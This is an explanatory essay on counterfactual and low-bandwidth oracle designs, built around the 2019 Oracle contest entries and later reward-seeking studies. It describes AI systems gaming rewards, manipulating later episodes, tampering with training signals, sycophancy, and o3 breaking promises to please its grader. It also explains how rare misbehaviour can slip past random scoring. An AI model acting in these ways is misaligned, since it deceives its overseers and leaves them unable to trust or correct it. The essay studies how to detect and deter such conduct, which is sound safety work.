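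A short list doesn't prevent this. The common data format from the previous section earned 9 if researchers adopted it and 2 if they didn't. If another foundation publicly backs the format, researchers adopt it, and the format becomes the best hidden answer for this foundation's answerer. The other foundation's answerer is in the same position, so each can settle on the format because the other has. A shared draw would solve the problem for operators who know about each other and agree to have their answers disappear on the same days.

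### Messages passed back through time

Overlapping predictions from a single operator can form a chain, and cousin_it won a share of the contest's prize money for pointing out this flaw. cousin_it had proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the message that people would write to their past selves a week later. People could extend its range by copying into each message what the following week's oracle had told them, so a year's news would come back in 52 steps. But if a hostile AI were going to appear during that year, it could write the message that people passed back and use it to make its own appearance more likely.

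cousin_it first suggested never using an oracle within the period that another oracle was predicting, which would require worldwide coordination. A better remedy came out of the discussion. Whenever an erasure hides an *N*-day prediction, people stop using oracles for *N* days. The prediction then describes a period with no later oracle's message to copy, and the chain breaks. Only a hostile AI that appears within those *N* days can still write to the past.

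How much time the oracle spends idle depends on *N*. With one prediction a day and a 1% erasure rate, an erasure comes after 100 days of predictions on average. A seven-day pause then leaves the oracle idle about 7% of the time, while a year's pause leaves it idle 78% of the time. The foundation would create the same kind of overlap if it asked a new question every three months and graded each pick after a year, because three later picks would be public before the grade arrived. Asking one question a year would avoid this overlap.

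Neither pauses nor separate rewards deal with a system that treats its choice as evidence about what its copies do. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that cares only about the present question, but gives a worse answer because doing so suggests that its past and future copies are doing the same, which benefits them all. They hope that training will produce systems that consider only what their answers cause, but both kinds of system would behave identically on ordinary training questions.

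### What random scoring leaves unsolved

So far we have assumed that the answerer cares only about a single episode. Whether developers can produce such a system depends on training. In the 2019 post that described erasure as supervised learning on randomly chosen episodes, Wei_Dai also has the system keep learning indefinitely. It can then adjust when the questions change, though it might perform badly, or even harmfully, while it adjusts.

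Wei_Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs safe, and listed the problems that remained:

- The system might come to believe that it is in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will alter its training signal at some chosen moment. It would then give the answer they wanted.
- A hostile AI or government in the real world might take control of the training signal, and the system might foresee this and help it.
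- A system that can't predict people exactly might approximate them with something that resembles a person but has different values.
- Training might produce a system with some aim other than doing well in the present episode, on the supposition that the draw will select it.

An approved list doesn't make any of the four less likely, but it limits the damage from all of them, since a system that believes it is in a simulation can at worst name the wrong proposal.

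In the discussion under the post, Alex Turner objected that a clever enough system might tamper with even a simple scoring machine. Wei_Dai replied with a further difficulty. Developers want a system that tries to match the label, but training can't distinguish it from one that tries to make the machine report a match, because the two behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper. Even a system that does try to match the label could do so by changing the label. Developers therefore need a system that ignores its power to change the label, which Wei_Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

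### Whether training favours the long view

A commenter called Ofer showed that a training method can evaluate each episode separately and still favour systems that plan for later ones. After each episode, Ofer's method leaves the system unchanged if it met its goal, and replaces all the system's internal settings with random ones if it failed.

Suppose most random settings that work at all give an honest system, which succeeds 80% of the time and so lasts five episodes on average. One in a hundred gives a system that uses its answers to make later questions easy, which succeeds 99.9% of the time and so lasts a thousand episodes on average. In the long run, a manipulative system is in place about two thirds of the time, although the method takes no account of later episodes.

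Wei_Dai pointed out that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, instead adjusts the network's settings in whatever direction would have improved the score in the current episode. It therefore discourages a system from giving up some of that score for a better one in a later episode. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary methods, which keep the systems that do well and discard the rest.

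Evan Hubinger, another entrant in *Contest*, was less reassured. He calls concern for later episodes non-myopia, and thinks it could arise even when the training method doesn't reward it. A system that learns to value later rewards within an episode might naturally keep valuing them past the end, particularly in the real world, where one episode affects the next. Paul Christiano replied that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the reward within each episode. He asks whether a method makes training more likely to produce a system with a given property. Ofer's method clearly does this for manipulation of later episodes, but he saw no obvious mechanism by which ordinary reinforcement learning would. Hubinger and Christiano could both be right, because Christiano's claim is about what the algorithm optimises, while Hubinger's is about what the resulting system learns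 to value.

Hubinger also found that a cleverer reward formula may make no difference to training. In his contest entry, a person answers hard questions with an oracle's help on smaller ones. Wei_Dai worried that the oracle's copies might make that person more predictable instead of better informed. Hubinger tried subtracting the average loss of the other copies from each copy's loss, so that they couldn't all gain together. But the subtracted average doesn't depend on that copy's own answer, so gradient descent makes the same adjustments with or without it.

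The foundation can at least avoid training methods that directly reward an answerer for the effect of its answers on later grades. If it trained ten answerers, ran each for ten years and kept the one with the highest total grade, it would favour any that had made later panels more generous. It should instead compare them on separate questions that none of their earlier answers could have affected.

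### Models that side with their grader

These arguments were about hypothetical systems in 2019, but by 2026 there was some evidence from real ones. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They wanted to find out whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it predicted would score well. Ordinary tests can't show this when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because both kinds of model then behave identically.

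Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Each copy was then given a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers put the beliefs in documents because a model that reads the grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and act as the test seems to require.

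The pattern was similar in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described preferences about style. The model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

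The o3 result is partly good news for the foundation, because all the reward schemes assume a system that pursues its reward, and o3 often does. It also means that the research digest is a real danger, since a model that breaks a promise to please its grader could easily learn to pick what its panel will enjoy. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model cares about more than one episode. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other aim, and a model that is protecting another aim has good reason to think about later episodes.

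Other recent work asks why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

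Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and high rewards tend to occur together. Suppose half of an answerer's picks are projects in daily contact with the judges, and these earn 8 while the rest earn 6. The covariance is 0.5 and the average reward is 7, so the share of such picks rises by about 7 points, to 57%. Contact with the judges needn't appear anywhere in the reward formula. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking*, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that merely accompanied quality spread as well.

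A trait that never shows up in the system's behaviour during training can't spread or shrink in this way. Concern for later episodes may be such a trait if it doesn't change the system's answer to any training question. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a hidden long-term aim might then weaken, because it needs extra reasoning that the system never uses in training. That would favour the foundation, but nobody has shown that it happens.

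*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader scores highly earns reward on every task, while a habit that suits one task earns reward only there. This effect would be weaker for an answerer trained only to choose research projects, but a foundation would probably start from a general model already trained on many tasks.

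### What a late draw can and cannot hide

Højmark and colleagues worry about how a reward-seeker behaves when it thinks no grader is present. Randomly choosing which episodes to score helps if the choice comes after the system answers and the system can't predict it. The system then can't save its good behaviour for the scored episodes. If it gives harmful answers in a tenth of all episodes, about a tenth of the scored episodes will contain them too.

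Rare misbehaviour can still escape notice. If the system gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 episodes and developers score 1% of episodes, they will see one such answer per 100,000 episodes on average. A system could also wait to misbehave until it gets a question that comes up only once, such as one about shutting it down. Developers would have a 1% chance of scoring that episode, the same as any other.

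The erasure rate matters if the system has an aim besides reward, but not if it pursues only reward. Suppose a good answer earns 0.8 when scored and a harmful one earns nothing, but having people act on the harmful answer is worth *g* to the system. At a 1% erasure rate, giving the harmful answer gains the system 0.99*g* on average and loses it 0.008 in reward, so the system comes out ahead whenever *g* is above about 0.008. If half of all episodes ended in erasure, *g* would have to be above 0.8. The foundation can therefore deter such a system by scoring more often, but it would then read fewer answers.

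The protection also ends if developers stop training the system, because no later draw can then change it. If the system detects this, perhaps from a date in a question, it may keep behaving well from habit, but not because the next episode might count.

Rubi and Johannes wrote that no existing method could guarantee that a system cares only about a single episode, or test whether it does. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 might now provide a partial test. The foundation could train one copy of its answerer on documents claiming that picking a water project leads to easier questions the following year, and another copy on documents claiming that it leads to harder ones. An answerer that cares only about this year's reward should pick the same project in both cases. If the picks differ, that would be strong evidence that the answerer also cares about later years. Identical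 picks would be weaker evidence that it cares only about this year, since it might not have believed the documents, or might care about something in later years that the documents didn't mention.

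## A worked design: choosing which criticism of a plan to investigate

Testing an answerer is slow when grading each answer takes a year. People can investigate a criticism of a plan in days, and one of the two ideas that shared the contest's low-bandwidth prize takes advantage of this.

William_S's entry in *Contest*, "Plan Criticism", starts with a plan for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought about what could be wrong with the plan, such as open questions and ways it might fail. The oracle picks one, and people draw another at random. A team spends equal time on both, then judges which was more useful to think about. The oracle earns its reward if the team chooses its pick.

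William_S is William Saunders, who later worked at OpenAI on language models that find other models' mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model gave them written criticisms. Their measurements also suggest that models can detect flaws they can't or don't put into words. An answerer could still flag these flaws, because it only has to point to a line and people then work out what is wrong.

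Suppose a laboratory plans to have one AI check another's work, and its staff write sixteen criticisms of the plan.

### Sixteen lines of thought

A choice among sixteen criticisms carries four bits of information. Before the answerer runs, someone removes two kinds of criticism from the list so that the worst choice would only waste a few days. The first kind would be dangerous to investigate, such as a criticism the team could test only by giving an AI access to the laboratory's network. The second kind concerns how the laboratory grades its answerers, since a team that spent two days on "the judges demand too much evidence" might start grading more generously.

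The laboratory's list leaves out any flaw that nobody has thought of. Another entry in *Contest* partly avoids this by splitting a written proposal into paragraphs and asking the oracle which one most deserves more time. The oracle can then pick a paragraph because it contains a hidden assumption that nobody has named. The laboratory could do the same by using four of its sixteen places for lines such as "something is wrong with section 3".

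A comment posted after the contest closed goes further and has the oracle highlight up to three paragraphs from a large collection of papers. If the collection has 100,000 paragraphs, a choice of three conveys about 47 bits, far more than a choice from a short list can.

### The rival, the researchers and the judges

The laboratory gives a reward of 1 if the pick beats its random rival and 0 if it loses. If judges are consistent, a pick ranked *r* wins with probability (16 − *r*)/15, so the best line always wins and a random pick wins half the time. Judges also find comparing two lines easier than scoring each one alone. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) had people rate several criticisms of the same program side by side, because ratings are more consistent within a comparison than between separate ones.

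The answerer gets the same reward for a win whether its pick exposed a fatal flaw or a spelling mistake, so it has little reason to pick a criticism with a 10% chance of exposing a fatal flaw. The laboratory can keep the simple reward if its staff investigate the few criticisms that might expose a fatal flaw, whatever the answerer picks.

Two researchers each investigate one line for two days without knowing which one the AI picked, then write reports of the same length. Someone has to enforce the equal time. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea. Those given human ideas worked for 113 hours on average, and those given AI ideas worked for 94.

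In William_S's version, the team that did the thinking also judges. The laboratory uses separate judges because McAleese and colleagues found that people typically rated their own criticisms higher than independent raters did. However, separate judges know less about the question than someone who has spent two days on it.

The judges wait for the reports before grading the sixteen lines. Grading them in advance would take much less work, but the study by Si and colleagues suggests it would be unreliable. In that study, blind reviewers scored ideas from an AI and from people before anyone tried them, and other reviewers scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale, the overall score fell by 2.0 for the AI's ideas and by 0.6 for people's. The early scores were mostly a weak guide to the later ones.

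The laboratory could also give its judges an AI's written assessment of the two reports. That might catch mistakes, but the judges would again be reading an AI's writing. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four reviewers worked from the same AI-written critique of a paper. They rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but we would expect similar ratings if the critique had steered all four reviewers the same way. The laboratory therefore lets both researchers use the same AI tools and gives the judges only the researchers' reports.

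The episode ends when the judges vote, and the next one uses a different plan and different judges.

### What 150 comparisons cost

Before relying on the answerer, the laboratory wants to know whether it does better than chance. Suppose its true win rate is 60%, which is what it would get by always picking the seventh-best line. The laboratory accepts a 5% risk of approving an answerer that picks at random, and wants an 80% chance of recognising one that wins 60% of the time. The number of comparisons it needs is

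*N* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

The answerer passes if it wins at least 87 of the comparisons. At two comparisons a week, the test takes about a year and a half, and the developers can't retrain the system during that time without starting the test again.

The test requires 306 investigations, or 612 days of research. Using a fresh list for each comparison also requires writing and checking 2,448 criticisms. Longer investigations would make the test impractical. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for about 100 hours' work, and 306 investigations on those terms would cost about $814,000. The *Contest* entry about paragraphs suggests three months for each investigation, and at that length the test would take 38 years.

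Fewer than 20 comparisons would usually be enough to recognise a much better answerer, one that won 80% of the time. But if the judges recognise the more useful line only two times in three, an answerer whose picks are better 80% of the time will win only 60% of its comparisons, and the laboratory will need all 153.

### Hiding some of the picks

The laboratory could add erasure, so that nobody sees the pick in the episodes that count. Suppose one episode in ten is erased. With label matching, the team investigates and ranks all sixteen lines in an erased episode, and the reward depends on the hidden pick's rank. With substitute scoring, the team investigates two random lines, and there is a reward only if the hidden pick is one of them and wins. The hidden pick is one of the two in one erased episode out of eight.

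| Scheme | Episodes needed for scoring | Investigations in those episodes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | 153 | 306 | 1.5 years |
| Label matching | 58 | 928 | 7 years |
| Substitute scoring | 1,224 | 2,448 | 65 years |

These figures assume that the same two researchers do all the investigations, at four lines a week. The total time includes the ordinary episodes, in which they investigate only the pick. Label matching needs fewer scored episodes because a full ranking gives more information than one win, but each ranking takes sixteen investigations.

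Judges could produce labels in a day by reading the sixteen lines and choosing the most promising one. The answerer would then learn to predict the judges' first impressions, which the reports were meant to improve on.

Erasure would remove only the credit judges give a line because they guess the AI picked it. With a harmless list and blind judges, that extra protection isn't worth five more years, let alone sixty.

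### Apparent insight

The most likely failure is that judges reward a line for making them feel they have understood something. The discussion in *Contest* identifies this problem with the entry about paragraphs, which would maximise "apparent insight rather than actual insight". According to the reply, the problem will remain until people can measure actual insight.

Suppose one criticism on the list is that the plan rests on a confused idea of what it means for an AI to understand a task. The researcher's report on it is fascinating but changes nothing in the plan. Another item on the list is the question of how long the checking system keeps its records. It keeps them for a week, but staff read them once a month, so most of them disappear before anyone sees them. If judges usually prefer the first report, an answerer that maximises its wins will learn to pick philosophical criticisms.

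Wen and colleagues' programming task is a useful comparison, and it didn't use the shortened stories that undermined their reading task. People checking programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained a model to pass the two simplest tests. People then approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, although hardly more of them were correct. The share of programs that people misjudged rose from 31% to 46%. An answerer that picks from a fixed list can't disguise a bad program, but it can learn which subjects its judges examine least carefully.

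The laboratory can't measure real insight directly, but it can look for signs that something else is winning.

### Telling a second panel which line the AI picked

A second panel reads the same pairs of reports, but its members know which line the AI picked. Their votes don't affect the reward. If the AI's pick wins more often with this panel than with the blind panel, the difference is the endorsement effect.

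The idea comes from medicine, and using it on an answerer is a new suggestion. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of how trial results are affected when people in the trial know who received the treatment. They conclude that assessors who know probably overstate the treatment's benefits, though the effect is modest. The size of the effect seems to depend on how much judgment the assessment requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no difference when it combined objective and subjective outcomes. But for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, one study found that unblinded assessment multiplied the odds ratio, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, by 0.64. If knowing the pick had a similar effect on the laboratory's judges, a line that won 60% of blind votes would win about 70% of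 votes from judges who knew the pick.

If knowing the pick turns 20% of the votes in its favour and 10% against it, the laboratory needs about 180 pairs of reports to detect a gap of that size with the same error rates as before. A small gap wouldn't show that the picks are good, because the philosophical report could impress both panels equally.

### Asking a new panel six months later

Six months after the vote, people who have seen neither report regrade both, using a record of what has happened since. The record should list events, such as whether anyone reproduced the flaw, rather than opinions, which could pass on the first panel's enthusiasm. If the answerer's picks won 65% of the time at first but win only 52% on regrading, much of their advantage came from findings that only seemed insightful. Most findings become less exciting with time, but this affects the randomly chosen rivals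 too, so it shouldn't explain the drop by itself.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar gap with chatbots that advised simulated customers. When customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction while the advice became worse than useless, partly because a chatbot claimed that products had features they lacked. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, both satisfaction and usefulness rose. A study with real users also favoured the second method.

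A new panel of judges needs new evidence, because with only the old reports it might repeat the first panel's mistake. McAleese and colleagues looked at answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When a second person rated such answers without help, only 6% received a much lower rating. The figure was 24% when an AI critic reported a problem and people reviewed the answer with its criticism.

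Regrading six months later to audit an answerer is also a suggestion, and it can miss problems. For example, the laboratory may have changed its plan because the first panel was enthusiastic, and the new panel may take that change as proof that the criticism mattered.

### Planting worthless and valuable options

The laboratory can add to some lists a criticism that flatters the judges but has no merit, such as "the plan makes too little use of the methods that this panel's members developed". Outside experts first confirm that it is not worth investigating. An answerer picking at random would choose it about 6 times in 100 such lists. Random picking would produce twelve or more choices only about 2% of the time, so that many would suggest that the answerer has learned to flatter. Even six would be disappointing, since a good answerer should avoid a worthless criticism almost every time.

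Flattery is likely to work on some judges. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality than another AI's. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed an AI to put either accuracy or agreement first. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time and the most agreeable version 9%. Yet about 400 people who used different versions for discussion or writing help found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying.

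But judges don't always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found, in three large collections of human ratings, that people preferred validating answers only slightly on average, and often when agreement was appropriate. The laboratory's judges may be hard to flatter. The laboratory can check by showing them the planted line in some extra comparisons that don't count towards the reward.

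Someone can also plant a serious mistake in the plan and add a dull but accurate description of it to the list. If the answerer doesn't pick that description, or picks it and loses, something is wrong with the answerer or the judges. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to hide bugs in code for a similar purpose, and found that people agreed more about which criticisms were good when they had a description of a known bug.

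Replacing the human judges with AI ones wouldn't solve the problem. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two research designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two designs affected their choices. They also favoured detailed and conventional designs, even when those features contained the flaw.

Planting such lines on an answerer's list is also a new suggestion, and a capable answerer may learn to recognise them. When McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, small models struggled and larger ones did better. The laboratory should therefore leave episodes with planted lines out of training. Otherwise the answerer could learn to avoid the planted lines while still picking flattering lines that staff wrote in good faith.

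### Watching what the answerer picks

The check that takes the least work is to sort every line by subject and count how often the answerer picks each subject. This too is a suggestion that has not been tested directly. Suppose a quarter of the lines on every list concern the judges' own specialities, and the answerer picks such lines 19 times in its first 75 episodes of training and 34 times in its last 75. Chance would produce a rise that large less than 1% of the time, so training has evidently taught the answerer something about those subjects.

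The count can't show whether the judges are overrating their own field or know it well enough to recognise important flaws. An outside panel can find out by regrading the reports from those episodes. If developers keep retraining the answerer until every check looks normal, they are in effect rewarding it for passing the checks, which makes the checks much less informative.

### "Bug Finder"

Shortly before the deadline, Armstrong reminded entrants that every question needed an automated way to check the answer. "Plan Criticism" won without one. Wei_Dai's "Bug Finder" comes closer to meeting the requirement. The oracle names a place in a program, and its reward depends on how serious a bug experts find there, so it gets nothing for an interesting report of a bug that doesn't exist. Experts can often prove that a bug exists by running the program and making it fail.

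But the reward depends on what the experts find, and experts miss bugs. The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program, yet they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics did. Suppose experts would find a subtle bug worth 10 only 20% of the time, and an obvious one worth 4 about 90% of the time. The expected reward is 2 for the subtle bug and 3.6 for the obvious one, so the answerer picks the obvious bug, which the experts might have found without its help.

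A useful comparison for the pick is the place in the program that ordinary fault-finding software ranks first. Comparing it with a random place wouldn't help, because most places have no bug and almost any real bug would win. Against the software's first choice, the answerer would earn the most reward by pointing to serious bugs that the software misses, although it would still have no reason to name a bug that the experts can't recognise.

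The seriousness of a bug is also a matter of opinion. Judges may give more credit for a dramatic bug that nobody could exploit in practice than for a boring one that corrupts a few records every day.

### "Pre-Crime 2"

In Wei_Dai's "Pre-Crime 2", the other low-bandwidth winner in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, investigators search the place that the oracle names. If they find enough evidence, they do a more thorough search of whoever it implicates. The reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover, and the oracle gets none if they find nothing. Physical evidence is harder to dispute than a judge's sense of insight.

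However, the answerer also loses nothing when the police search a basement and find it empty, even though the search disturbs the person who lives above it. Suppose one location has a 2% chance of revealing a crime rated 100, and another has a 60% chance of revealing one rated 3. The expected rewards are 2 and 1.8, so the answerer picks the first, and 98% of such searches disturb people without finding a crime. If investigators subtract 1 for every search that finds nothing, the expected rewards become 1.02 and 1.4, and the answerer picks the second.

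The reward is also the same whether a search uncovers a crime or causes one. If a search frightens a man into shooting at the police, investigators have found a serious crime at the named location. They should therefore count only crimes that were under way or in preparation before the search. Even then, planted evidence might fool them, and the answerer would earn as much for it as for evidence of a real crime.

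The oracle may earn nothing for predicting the crimes that matter most. Wei_Dai pointed out that the counterfactual version of the idea couldn't predict a crime that disabled the oracle or the system that rewards it. "Pre-Crime 2" has a similar gap, because investigators planning a crime themselves could search the right basement and report that it was empty.
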